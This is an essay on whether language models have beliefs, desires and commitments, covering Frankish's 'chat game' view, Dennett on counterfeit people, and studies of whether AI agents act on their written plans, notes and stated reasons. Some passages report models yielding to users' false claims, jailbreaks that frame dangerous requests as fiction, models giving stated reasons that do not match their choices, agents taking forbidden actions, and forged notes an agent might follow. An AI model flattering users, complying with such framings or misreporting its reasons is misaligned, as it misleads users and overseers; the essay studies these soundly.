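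On Frankish's account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv as the place of Balzac's wedding because it wanted to play the game and thought this was a good move. It thought so because it believed that the wedding took place there and that the question made this fact relevant. Frankish would explain a person's answer in much the same way, except that the person would also want to tell somebody something. He concludes that chatbots never inform or advise anyone. That conclusion depends on what it takes to assert something as well as on what chatbots want.

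The game has no connection to anything outside the text. Frankish contrasts it with the language games described by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, which people enter from perception and leave by acting. For example, a driver sees a traffic light change, thinks "It's red, so I should stop", and brakes. The chat game has an equivalent of the driver's thought, but not of seeing the light or braking.

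This also explains why Frankish doesn't think that people are merely playing the chat game. He admits that if we had only transcripts, treating people as players of the game might be the simplest way to interpret them too. But someone who says your hat is on fire may also run for water, and we couldn't make sense of everything she does by supposing that she only wants to make good conversational moves.

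### Why not "predict the next word"?

In a note, Frankish considers the suggestion that LLMs want to predict the next word, which may seem more natural given how they work. He allows that two intentional descriptions can fit one system, each picking out a real pattern. But the next-word description would hardly ever help anyone predict anything. To predict ChatGPT's answer about the bride, you would have to credit it with the belief that "Berdychiv" is likely to follow "Ewelina Hańska, Balzac's bride, was also in", and with a similar belief for every other word. You couldn't find out what those beliefs were without working through the network's design. If you instead credit ChatGPT with a belief about the wedding and a wish to give a cooperative answer, you can predict the gist of its reply in a moment.

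The next-word description also fits the finished assistant less well than it fits a base model. Millière and Buckner explain that the second stage of training favours replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. Frankish counts this as practice at the chat game, but one could also count it as training in three further aims.

### Can training supply a goal?

Desires can't require biological needs, even on Frankish's view, since his chess computer has no needs and still wants to play chess. Dennett's thermostat wants to keep something at a certain level. In a passage that Congdon quotes, Chalmers makes the same point about a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. If it has a map, we can interpret it as behaving like something that wants to cover the whole apartment. Chalmers calls such quasi-desires "cheap" and says they need not involve any mental states. On Frankish's shallow theory, a system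 has a desire if we need to ascribe that desire to predict what the system does, and he doesn't use a separate word for quasi-desires.

The argument from needs therefore takes away one good reason for ascribing communicative desires to chatbots, but it can't show on its own that they lack them. A thirsty animal needs water, so we can assume that it wants to drink before we have seen it do anything. We can't assume anything similar about a chatbot, so we have to rely on parsimony and ascribe only as many desires as we need to predict its replies. Frankish claims that the desire to play the chat game is enough for this, and his argument depends mostly on that claim.

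His explanation of why chatbots seem helpful doesn't settle the matter either. Training produced the helpful replies, but it also produced whatever desire a chatbot has to play the game, and if it can give a system one goal, it can presumably give it others. Evolution explains why parents want to feed their children, but nobody concludes that parents don't really want to. Frankish could answer that evolution gave parents a desire that shows in everything they do, whereas training has shaped only a chatbot's replies. That may be right, but this answer depends on how widely the desire shows rather than on its origin.

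In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin imagines meeting aliens who have industry, art and complicated social lives but none of our emotions or bodily sensations, perhaps not even hunger or pain. He thinks we could hardly understand their behaviour without attributing beliefs and desires to them. So a creature could have desires without anything like our needs. But the aliens would presumably have evolved and have needs of their own, so they are a poor guide to a system that has no needs.

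Dennett thought that AI systems could evolve too. In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), an interview about his memoir, he says that people can copy software very accurately, that it mutates very fast, and that anything with both properties evolves. He compares the result to bedbugs, rats and pigeons, which thrive around people although nobody controls their breeding. If he is right, programs that were good at getting copied would spread, whether or not they benefited anyone. A follower of Dennett could then talk about what those programs need, as we talk about what an apple tree needs. This reasoning hardly applies to the ChatGPT that Frankish questioned, since OpenAI decided how many copies of it to run.

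### One desire or several

The desire to play explains something that a pure role-play view leaves unexplained. When an actor plays an angry man, the character shouts because the actor intends him to seem angry. Shevlin objects that if a chatbot had no mental states at all, nothing similar would explain why the characters it plays are so predictable. One possible explanation is that it stitches together familiar patterns from human writing. Shevlin compares this to the Surrealists' game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result usually makes some sense although no single author planned it. He thinks the comparison suits base models, whose tone and personality change unpredictably, much better than trained assistants, which keep to a steady character and purpose. He quotes the writer Erik Hoel, who likened the early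 GPT-3 to "a schizophrenic mad god" and ChatGPT to "a celestial bureaucrat".

Frankish can explain the steadiness by saying that the same player is always playing the same game. Shevlin suggests predicting an assistant's replies by treating it as trying to be helpful, honest and harmless. A third possibility is Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Two awkward requests show where these motives would lead to different replies.

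| What the system wants | A user insists that the Earth is flat | A user asks how to make a poisonous gas |
|---|---|---|
| To play the chat game | It disagrees, because replies should be true | It explains clearly, unless a further rule forbids it |
| To please the user | It agrees | It explains |
| To be helpful, honest and harmless | It disagrees | It refuses |

The evidence on the first request is mixed. The models that gave in when Sokol and colleagues appealed to friendship behaved like a system that wants to please. The later models that resisted those appeals but yielded to sceptical arguments fit the chat game better, since conceding a point you can't answer is part of cooperative conversation.

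The second request is harder for Frankish to explain. Developers train assistants to refuse such requests, but under Grice's maxims alone, the best reply would be a full, true and clear answer. Frankish could add a rule against dangerous replies, since he says his sketch of the game needs a lot more detail. But each added rule makes the description less simple. If we also need rules about privacy, medical advice and users in distress, we have one desire and a long list of rules, which is no simpler than a few separate desires. We could describe a nurse in the same way, as wanting only to play the nursing game, in which making patients comfortable is a good move. Economists go further and represent almost any consistent person as maximising a single quantity. So the fact that we can describe a system as having one desire means little unless we also count what we had to include in that desire.

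Frankish's point about non-linguistic behaviour gives a better reason for treating the nurse and the chatbot differently. The nurse may worry about a patient on the way home and ring the ward without being asked. A chatbot's concern for a user shows only in its replies, so we can predict its behaviour just as well if we call that concern a rule of the game. An agent can do more than reply, so its aims can also show in its other actions.

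One could test even a chatbot by changing the rules of its game. In Frankish's game, a user's instructions can suspend the maxim of quality or any other. A system that only wanted to play should accept a new rule that makes dangerous answers good moves, as a chess player will happily try a variant in which the pawns move backwards. A system that wanted to avoid harm should refuse. Assistants readily switch to fiction or verse but usually resist instructions to be dangerous, which suggests a stable aim. But some jailbreaks work by presenting a dangerous request as part of a story, as if the model's caution were a rule that the right framing could suspend. Frankish could also explain the refusals by saying that the game's permanent rules outrank the rules for a session.

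It was reasonable to keep the explanation simple by ascribing a single desire to the ChatGPT of early 2023. If developers have trained a model to keep to certain aims even when the user would prefer otherwise, ascribing those aims directly seems at least as simple. That wouldn't show that the model wants to communicate with anyone, since it could aim to avoid producing dangerous text without caring what happens to the people who read it.

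### A penthouse without lower floors

Frankish's second argument starts from his theory of superbelief, in which people collect sentences they take to be true, reason from them, and act on the conclusions. He compares them to a general who plays a war game to decide where to put real troops. An LLM plays the game but has no troops, in that it doesn't act on the conclusions it reaches.

Frankish thinks a chatbot lacks more than an opportunity to act. When Nadia stood in the shop with a tin of soup, she had to bring to mind, out of everything she believed, the fact about monosodium glutamate. She had to treat the next day's exam as more important than supper, stop thinking at some point, and then put the tin back. She couldn't have made all these choices by explicit reasoning, because that reasoning would have required further choices about premises and goals. Frankish says that people ultimately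 rely on basic, unconscious abilities of the kind that other animals also have, and that they make such choices in light of their needs as living things.

To show how these abilities fit together, he uses Dennett's Tower of Generate-and-Test. The creatures on each floor have a better way of finding solutions to life's problems than those on the floor below. Take the problem of poisonous berries:

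- Darwinian creatures live on the ground floor. Natural selection has given them useful responses, so a beetle may avoid the berries from birth because beetles that ate them left fewer descendants.
- Skinnerian creatures learn by trial and error. A rat that eats a berry and falls ill will leave the others alone.
- Popperian creatures use what they know about the world to work out where an action would lead, and try only the promising ones. A monkey that has seen another fall ill might not need to taste the berries itself.
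- Gregorian creatures have language and other cultural tools, so a child can learn about the berries from a book.

Dennett named the last three after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, the philosopher Karl Popper and the psychologist Richard Gregory. Frankish adds a penthouse for Gregorian creatures who have learned to commit themselves to premises and reason from them consciously. He calls them Dennettian creatures. One of them might decide never to eat a berry she can't name, and stick to that even when she is hungry on a walk.

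Frankish says an LLM has "a supermind without a mind, a penthouse without the lower floors", though he thinks the penthouse rests on a slender Darwinian competence with language. The philosopher Anna Strasser suggested to him that an LLM resembles a Skinnerian creature during pretraining, when its errors change its weights, and a Darwinian one again afterwards, when its intelligence is frozen. That describes the weights well, but not everything that happens in a conversation. Models can learn from their prompts. Claude also had "rabbit" ready before it began the line of verse that would end with it, which at least resembles the Popperian habit of choosing a step according to where it leads.

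### Is the basic mind really missing?

The two arguments are hard to reconcile. In the first, Frankish credits LLMs with millions of beliefs, which he says are of the basic, shallow kind. He also credits them with a desire. In his theory of people, a basic mind is a system of basic beliefs and desires, so by his own definitions an LLM does seem to have one.

Frankish might reply that an LLM's beliefs are really about sentences, and so aren't the kind that animals have. But he suspects that this reading is equivalent to the ordinary one, so he can't rely on it much. A better reply is that a basic mind needs more than beliefs. It also has to notice problems, decide which matter and choose how to tackle them. Someone could know an encyclopedia by heart and still be very bad at deciding what to do. LLMs would then have a lopsided basic mind, with a great deal of information and very little to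 want or decide. This conclusion is less striking than "a supermind without a mind", but it agrees with the first argument.

Frankish also says that when LLMs seem to reason explicitly, they are mimicking the human reasoning in their training data. This is in tension with a shallow theory, which puts no conditions on how a system comes to behave as it does. If we can predict a chatbot's later steps only by supposing that it is reasoning from a certain premise, then on a shallow theory it is reasoning from that premise, however it learned to do so. Children also learn to reason by copying adults. The charge of mimicry would be fair if the pattern broke down, for example if the chatbot wrote out a premise and then gave an answer that didn't depend on it.

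Explicit reasoning in an LLM may also depend on implicit processes. When a model writes out a long division, each written step comes from a pass through the network that involves no written reasoning. The network has to determine which fact to use next and when to stop. In Frankish's own account of people, slow thinking consists of prompts that we give ourselves, and fast, unconscious processes supply the answers. An LLM that writes before it answers seems to work similarly, but it may lack the part that depends on needs, which made Nadia care about the exam.

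The desire to play the chat game could supply a little of this. Suppose a user who is planning a novel tells a chatbot to assume that Balzac married in Paris. Forgetting this halfway through the outline would be a bad move, so a system that wanted to play well, and believed that it was working from this premise, would have a motive for keeping to it. In Frankish's theory, a person's premising policy consists of beliefs and desires much like these, so the system would have some basis for such a policy. The policy wouldn't be a superbelief, though, because it would end with the conversation, much as Ally stops assuming her client's innocence when she leaves work.

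Frankish doesn't want to press the comparison between chatbots and human minds too hard. He uses it to illustrate what LLMs lack, but the Tower can't prove that they lack it. The lower floors evolved first because there was no other way to reach the top. Engineers, however, had a vast amount of text that people on the top floors had already written. Whether a system trained on that text also needs the lower floors, or learns some equivalent of them, depends on what it can do.

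### Dennett on chatbots and counterfeit people

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes training GPT-3 further on Dennett's works and testing whether it could produce philosophy of expert quality. Dennett calls the result DigiDan in *I've Been Thinking*. People tried to pick out his own answers from DigiDan's. Those with more training in philosophy did better, while those with none scored close to chance. Dennett says he approved of almost all the DigiDan answers that fooled the experts, though he didn't wish he had written any of them.

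In 2022, he wrote that DigiDan had "competence without comprehension". But he wondered whether part of the human brain also generates phrases without understanding them. The brain might then pass these phrases through a series of filters, each of which discards the bad ones and varies the rest. With enough filters, competence might become a rough sort of comprehension. If so, an LLM could be a realistic model of one stage in how people come to say things, even if it lacked the later stages.

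By June 2023, Dennett had changed his mind about some of this. In a postscript, he says that LLMs "sorta" understand, a word he used for capacities that a system has only in part. He also takes up the chat game, citing a piece by Frankish from 2 November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. In Dennett's version, an LLM has one fixed intention, to win the game. He says the intentional stance is then a good but risky way to interpret "the counterfeit people they create". Frankish reports that Dennett approved of his line of argument but died before seeing the final chapter.

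Dennett's wording separates the player, the LLM, which wants to win, from the character it creates, which may seem to want all sorts of things, such as to comfort you. We can predict the replies by thinking about what the character would say, but we may then forget the player, whose aims may be quite different. Frankish says the LLM wants to play, not to win, and his game has no opponent or score. If winning means getting people to accept the character as real, Dennett's version of the game is much less innocent than Frankish's.

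Dennett wrote about that danger in an essay for *The Atlantic* in May 2023. *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) quotes passages in which Dennett compares AI systems that pass for people to counterfeit money, because both destroy trust. He says that we take the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly to us, which is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". The essay calls for watermarks to identify AI output. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reports that the essay also calls for severe penalties for disabling the watermarks, and for companies to be liable for any misuse of their products.

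One reader commented on Daily Nous that if it is useful to treat counterfeit people as real, Dennett, who wrote *The Intentional Stance*, has little basis for objecting to them. Schliesser answers that being an intentional system doesn't make something a person. Every person is an intentional system, but personhood is a moral or legal status, and on Dennett's theory a chess computer can have beliefs without having that status. It is a mistake to infer that something is a person because it is an intentional system, and companies can design chatbots to encourage that mistake.

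If Frankish is right that a chatbot wants only to play the chat game, a user is correct to think that it knows about Balzac but mistaken to think that it wants to help her. He worries that people will trust a chatbot's answers because it seems to care about them, and that others will exploit this trust. He also fears that engineers will train systems to treat friendship, business and politics as further games, without any of the attitudes that led people to take part in them.

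If we want artificial general intelligence at all, Frankish would build the Tower from the ground up, beginning with social robots. Dennett made a similar suggestion in 1978, when he urged AI researchers to stop modelling isolated skills such as chess and build a whole simple creature that looked after itself, such as a three-wheeled Martian iguana. Frankish sees a practical advantage in this approach, because we could manage such creatures by appealing to their interests and teaching them to control themselves. A chatbot has no such interests, so we can only regulate the people who make and use it.

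But a machine with interests could also have complaints. Dennett recalls a science-fiction story he once sketched with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. A company builds a superintelligent system and asks it to handle airline reservations, but the system protests bitterly that it is bored and enslaved. The engineers can't stop the protests because the system's emotions can't be separated from its ability to calculate. So the company hires a prominent intellectual to travel the world telling people that nothing a computer says should count as a genuine speech act.

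## Whether written reasoning guides what AI agents do

The airline system in Dennett's story used some of its sentences to book seats. Frankish wrote that chatbots only shuffle sentences and put the results to no further use. He suggested that we use the results ourselves, treating chatbots as extensions of our own superminds and drawing on them for ideas and hypotheses that serve our needs. That was fair to a program that could only reply. An agent in 2026 typically writes a plan, runs commands, edits files, reads the results and leaves notes for itself when a job is too long for its context window. It writes some of its sentences for its own later use, whether or not a person ever reads them.

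The jobs can be long. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have been getting better quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Time horizons are also an uneven scale. When Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

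None of this is evidence of belief, since an agent might complete a day's work just by reacting sensibly to whatever is on the screen. But in a long task, an agent can write something down early and need it much later.

### Five checks on a written premise

To see whether an agent has a premising policy, or standing commitment to a premise, we can check five things about a sentence it has written:

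- endorsement: the agent puts the sentence forward as true, and isn't just quoting it or trying it out
- retention: it keeps to the sentence for as long as the sentence matters, unless it meets evidence against it
- inference: it draws conclusions from the sentence
- action: it acts on those conclusions
- dependence: it acts as it does because it endorsed the sentence, and would otherwise have acted differently.

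Suppose an agent is merging the membership lists of a walking club's branches. In the first hour it finds the date 04/23/2026 in the Bristol list, which makes sense only if the month comes first, so it writes in its notes file, "The Bristol branch writes the month first." Four hours later it has to schedule a reminder for when a Bristol member's one-year membership ends, and the list gives her joining date as 05/06/2026.

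The agent wrote the note as a flat statement and had a good reason for it, so the note passes the check for endorsement. If the agent had copied the same words from a member's email and added "worth checking", it would have recorded the sentence without endorsing it.

Retention requires the agent to reread its notes as well as save them, because by the fourth hour the early part of the work may no longer fit in the text that the model can take in at once. The agent also has to keep its position if the branch secretary insists, without evidence, that everyone in England writes the day first. Models have given up correct answers about the shape of the Earth under this kind of pressure.

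The agent then has to infer that this member joined on 6 May, not 5 June. The note doesn't mention her, and the list may have a name like "BRS_members", so matching words won't be enough. Frankish points out that we don't always phrase a premise exactly the same way, so a commitment has to allow for some variation in wording. If the agent sets the reminder for late April 2027 instead of late May, it has acted on what it inferred.

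Dependence is harder to check, because the agent could set the reminder for the right date without using the note. It might look at the rows above, see another 23 and work out the format again. To test this, we could copy the run just before the agent opens its notes, change "month" to "day" in one copy and let both continue. If the altered copy sets the reminder for late May, the agent was relying on the note. The test works only if the remaining rows don't reveal the format. If they do, an agent that noticed the contradiction and corrected its notes would set the same date as one that never read them.

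### Keeping to a plan

Much of the research concerns plans, which are closer to what Frankish calls superdesires, or commitments to treat certain outcomes as goals, but the same checks apply to them. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) sets out rules for judging whether an agent kept to a plan it announced. The evaluator compares the plan with a record of what the agent did, and ignores whether the plan was good. If the agent openly revised the rest of its plan, the evaluator judges it by the revised version. That seems right for commitments in general, since someone who changes her mind for a reason hasn't forgotten what she decided.

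Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix real faults in software. In the standard set-up, the agent's instructions told it to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduced the fault, patch the code and then check the patch. Each run got one score for how many of these four phases it included, another for how many it began in the right order, and a third for how far it avoided phases outside the plan. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three. An agent that wrote its test before looking at the code, but otherwise did as instructed, would get

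(1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91

An agent that looked at the code, patched it and stopped would score 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or about 0.63 overall.

The four models that Liu and colleagues tested differed in how they followed the plan. Devstral-small kept to the order but added phases of its own, while GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduced the fault. Runs that followed the plan more closely were more likely to fix the fault. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced departures from it and improved the results, even though the plan was already in the agent's instructions. A sentence can evidently stay in an agent's text while its influence fades, perhaps because error messages and file contents accumulate after it.

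Another result is odd if we think of the plan as a set of premises, since a premise should affect what an agent does through its content. When the experimenters removed a phase from the plan, performance fell even for agents that had usually ignored that phase. The deleted instruction had been affecting performance, but not by getting the agent to carry it out. Without any plan, the agents fell back on routines learned in training and fixed fewer faults. The plans came from engineers, not the agents, so the runs provide evidence about retention and action but very little about endorsement.

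Agents can act too readily on what they assume. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents had some tools that inspected their surroundings and others that changed them, and a run ended if an agent tried something that the situation didn't allow. The agents changed things far more often than they inspected them, and most of the failed runs ended with a forbidden action. This suggests poor judgement more than a lack of commitments, since an agent that acts on an unchecked premise is still acting on a premise. Some agents also had a memory for reflections on their own work, but they did no better than agents built on ReAct, a standard design in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions. If the reflections influenced the agents' actions at all, they didn't improve the results.

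### Changing a step and watching the answer

It is easier to test whether a model depends on its written reasoning in a single chain of thought than over a day of an agent's work. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. They might change a 2 to a 7 in an arithmetic problem or, in a multiple-choice question, insert a confident claim that a wrong option was right. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer, detect it and recover, or reach the right answer as though the altered step weren't there.

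The table gives the share of cases in which each model followed the error.

| Type of question | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on questions that were harder for them. In the first tests, only the school arithmetic had altered numbers, so the kind of error might have explained the difference. Jia and Mu then tested Gemma with false statements in school arithmetic, which it followed in 6.5% of cases, and with altered numbers in much harder arithmetic, which it followed in 64.5%, so difficulty clearly matters more than the kind of error. The figure for the puzzles is probably too high, since human raters who checked a random sample put it at 24%, but they still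 rated the exam questions lower, at 15%, and school arithmetic at 0%.

Whether written reasoning guides a model depends on how hard the problem is. On easy problems, the steps resemble working written out after the answer is known, but on hard ones the model seems to need them. This is encouraging for agents, because a model couldn't do most of their long tasks in a single pass. But the models tested were small, and recent models solve more problems without visible reasoning.

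The DeepSeek model had learned from a model trained to reason, and it seldom followed planted errors of any kind. It may still have used its written reasoning and caught the errors, as we would hope an accountant would if somebody altered a line in her working. A model that followed every planted error would be relying completely on its written steps, but it would be reasoning badly.

A wrong answer after an edit can also mean only that the edit confused the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore uses only edits that point to a particular new answer, so that the experimenters can see whether the model gives that answer. In the walking club's case, changing "month" to "day" should move the reminder to late May if the model follows the edited reasoning, while a reminder in August might only be a sign of confusion.

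An unchanged answer is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have drawn the same information from elsewhere in its reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could still reach the right answer after an edit to an important step, and attributes this to redundancy in the rest of the chain.

Even within one chain, some steps affect the answer and others don't. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how probable each answer was after every step. The model usually went from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer well before it stopped writing, often in a single step, and the later steps left that answer's probability unchanged. Stopping the model at that point cut the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. Someone who reads the whole chain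 will therefore take some sentences as reasons for the answer even though the model wrote them after settling on it. The sudden shift to a confident answer looks a little like making up one's mind, though it doesn't show that the model would stand by its answer in another conversation.

### Choices and the reasons models give

Editing experiments test whether a model's sentences affect its answers. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked instead whether the reason a model gives for a choice matches the pattern in its other choices. They tested four families of smaller models, each with and without extended thinking. In one set of problems, the model chose between two drugs described as low, medium or high in efficacy, adherence (how well patients keep taking the drug), safety and durability. It then said which attribute had mattered most. Other problems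 concerned public policies and software.

The researchers used a model's choices on 400 pairs of options to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, then tested the weights on 100 new pairs. Suppose the weights are 2 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for adherence. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and adherence, two levels worse on safety and equal on durability. The score for A is 2 + 0.5 − 1.6 = 0.9, and efficacy adds the most to it. The formula that turns a probe's score into a probability converts 0.9 to a 71% chance that the model will choose A. If the model chooses A but its stated main reason is adherence, that reason doesn't match the estimated weights.

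The weights correctly predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the stated reason matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches occurred when the top attributes were nearly tied. The stated and inferred reasons disagreed 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the leading attribute was least ahead, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where it was furthest ahead. The models also weren't naming attributes at random, since they named the thickness of the border on the drug's label in only about 0.2% of cases when Freedman and Toni substituted it for durability.

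They also took 314 cases in which the stated and inferred reasons differed, and removed each attribute in turn from the description. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. So the stated attribute often affected the choice, even when another attribute mattered more.

Freedman and Toni use "superficial belief", a term that comes from Schwitzgebel's superficialism, in a weak sense. The models choose as if they had priorities among the attributes, but the priorities hold only roughly, and the models can only partly put them into words. Freedman and Toni don't claim that LLMs have beliefs in general, or that these priorities connect with any wider view of the world. In Frankish's terms, the priorities are closer to basic beliefs and desires than to superbeliefs, because the models never committed themselves to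 them.

The answer format also limits what the study can show about written reasons. A model had to reply in a form such as "A. Safety.", with the choice before the reason, so without extended thinking the written reason couldn't have guided the choice. With extended thinking, the match improved for three of the four families on all three topics. Those models may have settled on a reason before choosing, or they may just have had more opportunity to work out what their reason was. The match got worse for the fourth family, Ministral, but its versions with and without extended thinking were trained separately.

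### People misreport their reasons too

People often give reasons that had little to do with what they did. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had made any difference. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then, without telling them, handed them the one they had rejected. Most of the time people didn't notice, and explained why they had preferred it. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely making up an explanation.

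People also misname the causes of their quick choices, so when a model does this, that alone doesn't show that it has no beliefs. But the shoppers were wrong about why they had a preference; they hadn't adopted a rule about stockings and then ignored it. On Frankish's theory, people can commit themselves to a premise and act on it even though they have no special authority over their basic beliefs. So if the club's agent writes that Bristol puts the month first and then enters 5 June, it has failed to act on its stated premise, and confabulation doesn't excuse that.

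People also neglect their commitments, leaving lists unread and breaking resolutions. A fair comparison would give human clerks the same membership lists, alter one line of their notes overnight and count how many reminders they sent on the wrong date. Even then we would know less about the clerks than about the model, because nobody can rerun a clerk from the same moment with one word changed. We usually assume that people's considered views guide what they do, on weaker evidence than researchers can collect about a model.

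### What a notes file adds

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran the experiment closest to altering the Bristol note. They studied agents that save material from earlier tasks and consult it in later ones. The material included full records of successful attempts and short lessons drawn from successes and failures. They blanked out each kind in turn or replaced it with something irrelevant. They also garbled some of the lessons and replaced others with strings of symbols.

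Agents generally did much worse without usable records, but corrupting the lessons usually made little difference. In one system that stored only lessons, removing them lowered success on web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols did hardly any harm. The presence of a note seems to have helped more than its content. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemini 3 Pro, and in other systems GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also relied much more on records than on lessons.

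This seems to count against dependence, but it is partly because many of the lessons were vague or belonged to tasks the model could already do. An agent probably knows from its training to check that a page has loaded before clicking, so corrupting that lesson changes nothing. But it can't know from its training how the Bristol branch writes its dates. Facts noted during a task may well guide agents more than general advice does, though Zhao and colleagues didn't test them separately. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes building the comparison into the agent. The system would compare the model's answers with a stored memory, without it and with an altered version, to select memories that improve the answer.

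On the present evidence, agents often pass the checks for endorsement, inference and action. They state plans and findings as true, draw conclusions from them and act on the results. They only partly pass the checks for retention and dependence. A file preserves a sentence perfectly, but the agent may not consult it. Dependence on the text is strongest where the model couldn't manage without it, and weak for easy steps and general advice.

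Chatbots' commitments rarely outlast a conversation, but with notes the agent can stop work on the membership lists tonight and continue from the same premise tomorrow. A different model could also use the note, although it would then be acting on a premise it hadn't adopted itself. A notes file can be evidence that the agent committed itself to a premise, but it can't give the agent the wish to honour that commitment. In people, that wish comes from the basic mind, which Frankish thinks LLMs lack.

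A bare note also doesn't show who wrote it. If somebody changes "The Bristol branch writes the month first" to "The Bristol branch writes the day first", the agent may follow the new version just as readily. A person might also trust a forged line in her own handwriting, but she might remember puzzling over the date 04/23/2026. The agent could protect itself by recording its reason with the rule. If it then found the note "The Bristol branch writes the day first, because the list contains 04/23/2026", it could see that the reason didn't support the rule and go back to the list.

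## Whether language models assert what they say

When the walking club's agent writes "The Bristol branch writes the month first" in its notes file, it leaves itself a reminder. Suppose the branch secretary then emails to ask how the club is reading her dates, and the agent replies with the same sentence. A volunteer who sent that reply would have told her something, and she could complain to him if it turned out to be wrong, but it is less clear that the agent has told her anything.

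The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three kinds of act that a speaker can perform. The volunteer performs a locutionary act by producing a meaningful sentence, and an illocutionary act in saying it, which is to inform the secretary about the dates. He may also reassure or annoy her by saying it, which would be a perlocutionary act. Frankish explains that the volunteer can inform her just by using the right words, as long as she understands them, but whether he reassures her depends partly on her. Assertion is an illocutionary act, close to stating or claiming.

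Frankish grants that chatbots say things and perform one illocutionary act, making a move in the chat game. He denies that they assert, suggest, advise, warn or apologise, because they have no wish to communicate. He also denies that they perform perlocutionary acts, although he knows that their replies comfort and alarm people. This second denial seems too strict. A person can alarm someone without meaning to, and a chatbot does the same if its mistaken remark about a gas leak sends a family running into the street. The speaker's purpose more plausibly matters for assertion, but philosophers disagree about whether it does.

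### Four accounts of assertion

On the simplest account, to assert something is to express a belief in it, though this leaves out lies, which are assertions too. If Frankish is right that ChatGPT believed that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and answered as it did partly for that reason, then on this account it seems to have asserted this. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, suggest that an asserter needs at least the capacity to believe or disbelieve what it says. They quote the philosopher Bernard Williams, who tied assertion to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". By that standard, a machine that could only print out its beliefs would not be asserting them.

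An LLM can produce sentences that conflict with its other answers, but it is harder to establish whether it decides to do so. Williams and Bayne cite a 2023 study that found "function vectors" in LLMs, which are compact internal states that stand for a task, such as translating from English to Spanish or finding a word's opposite. By changing these states, researchers could start or stop the task across a wide range of texts. The states therefore function partly like intentions, though an intention to translate a sentence is still very different from an intention to tell the secretary about her dates.

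Cohen also asked whether, on this account, we should presume that people's statements express what they believe or what they accept. When the lawyer tells the jury that her client was in Leeds, she is insincere if statements express belief, but sincere if they express acceptance. The second answer would also make it easier to count LLMs as sincere, if they can accept things in Cohen's sense without believing them. But it doesn't fit every setting. If the lawyer tells her husband over supper that her client is innocent, he will reasonably assume that she thinks so. The jury won't assume this, because everyone in court knows that lawyers are there to argue for their clients. A chatbot's user is often more like the husband, since she may not know what premises the operator has given the chatbot.

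Paul Grice, whose maxims Frankish uses for the chat game, proposed a more demanding account in 1957. For the agent to tell the secretary how it reads her dates, it would have to intend

1. that she come to believe what it wrote,
2. that she recognise this intention, and
3. that she believe it partly because she recognises the intention.

These conditions distinguish telling someone something from leaving a clue. If the volunteer circles 04/23/2026 on a printout and leaves it where the secretary will find it, he may get her to believe that the month comes first, but he hasn't told her so.

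Grice's account sets a demanding standard for LLMs, because it requires intentions about what other people think. Williams and Bayne report that LLMs seemed good at reasoning about people's mental states in early tests, but that more detailed studies, published in 2023 and 2024, found the ability brittle. Even a model that passed every such test might not use the ability when it answers a question about Balzac. But the account may also be too demanding for people. Williams and Bayne cite evidence that adults in conversation often rely on cruder shortcuts. And a student in an oral exam who says that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 surely asserts it, though she knows that the examiner already believes it.

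Robert Brandom explains assertion by the responsibility speakers take on, not by what they intend. On his account, to assert something is to make a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons, and to become answerable for it. A blog essay, *The Space of Reasons*, applies this to a message a coding assistant might write, "Off-by-one error in line 47". The message has the grammar of a claim, but that isn't enough to make it an assertion, since a recording of someone saying that the door is locked has that grammar too and isn't an assertion.

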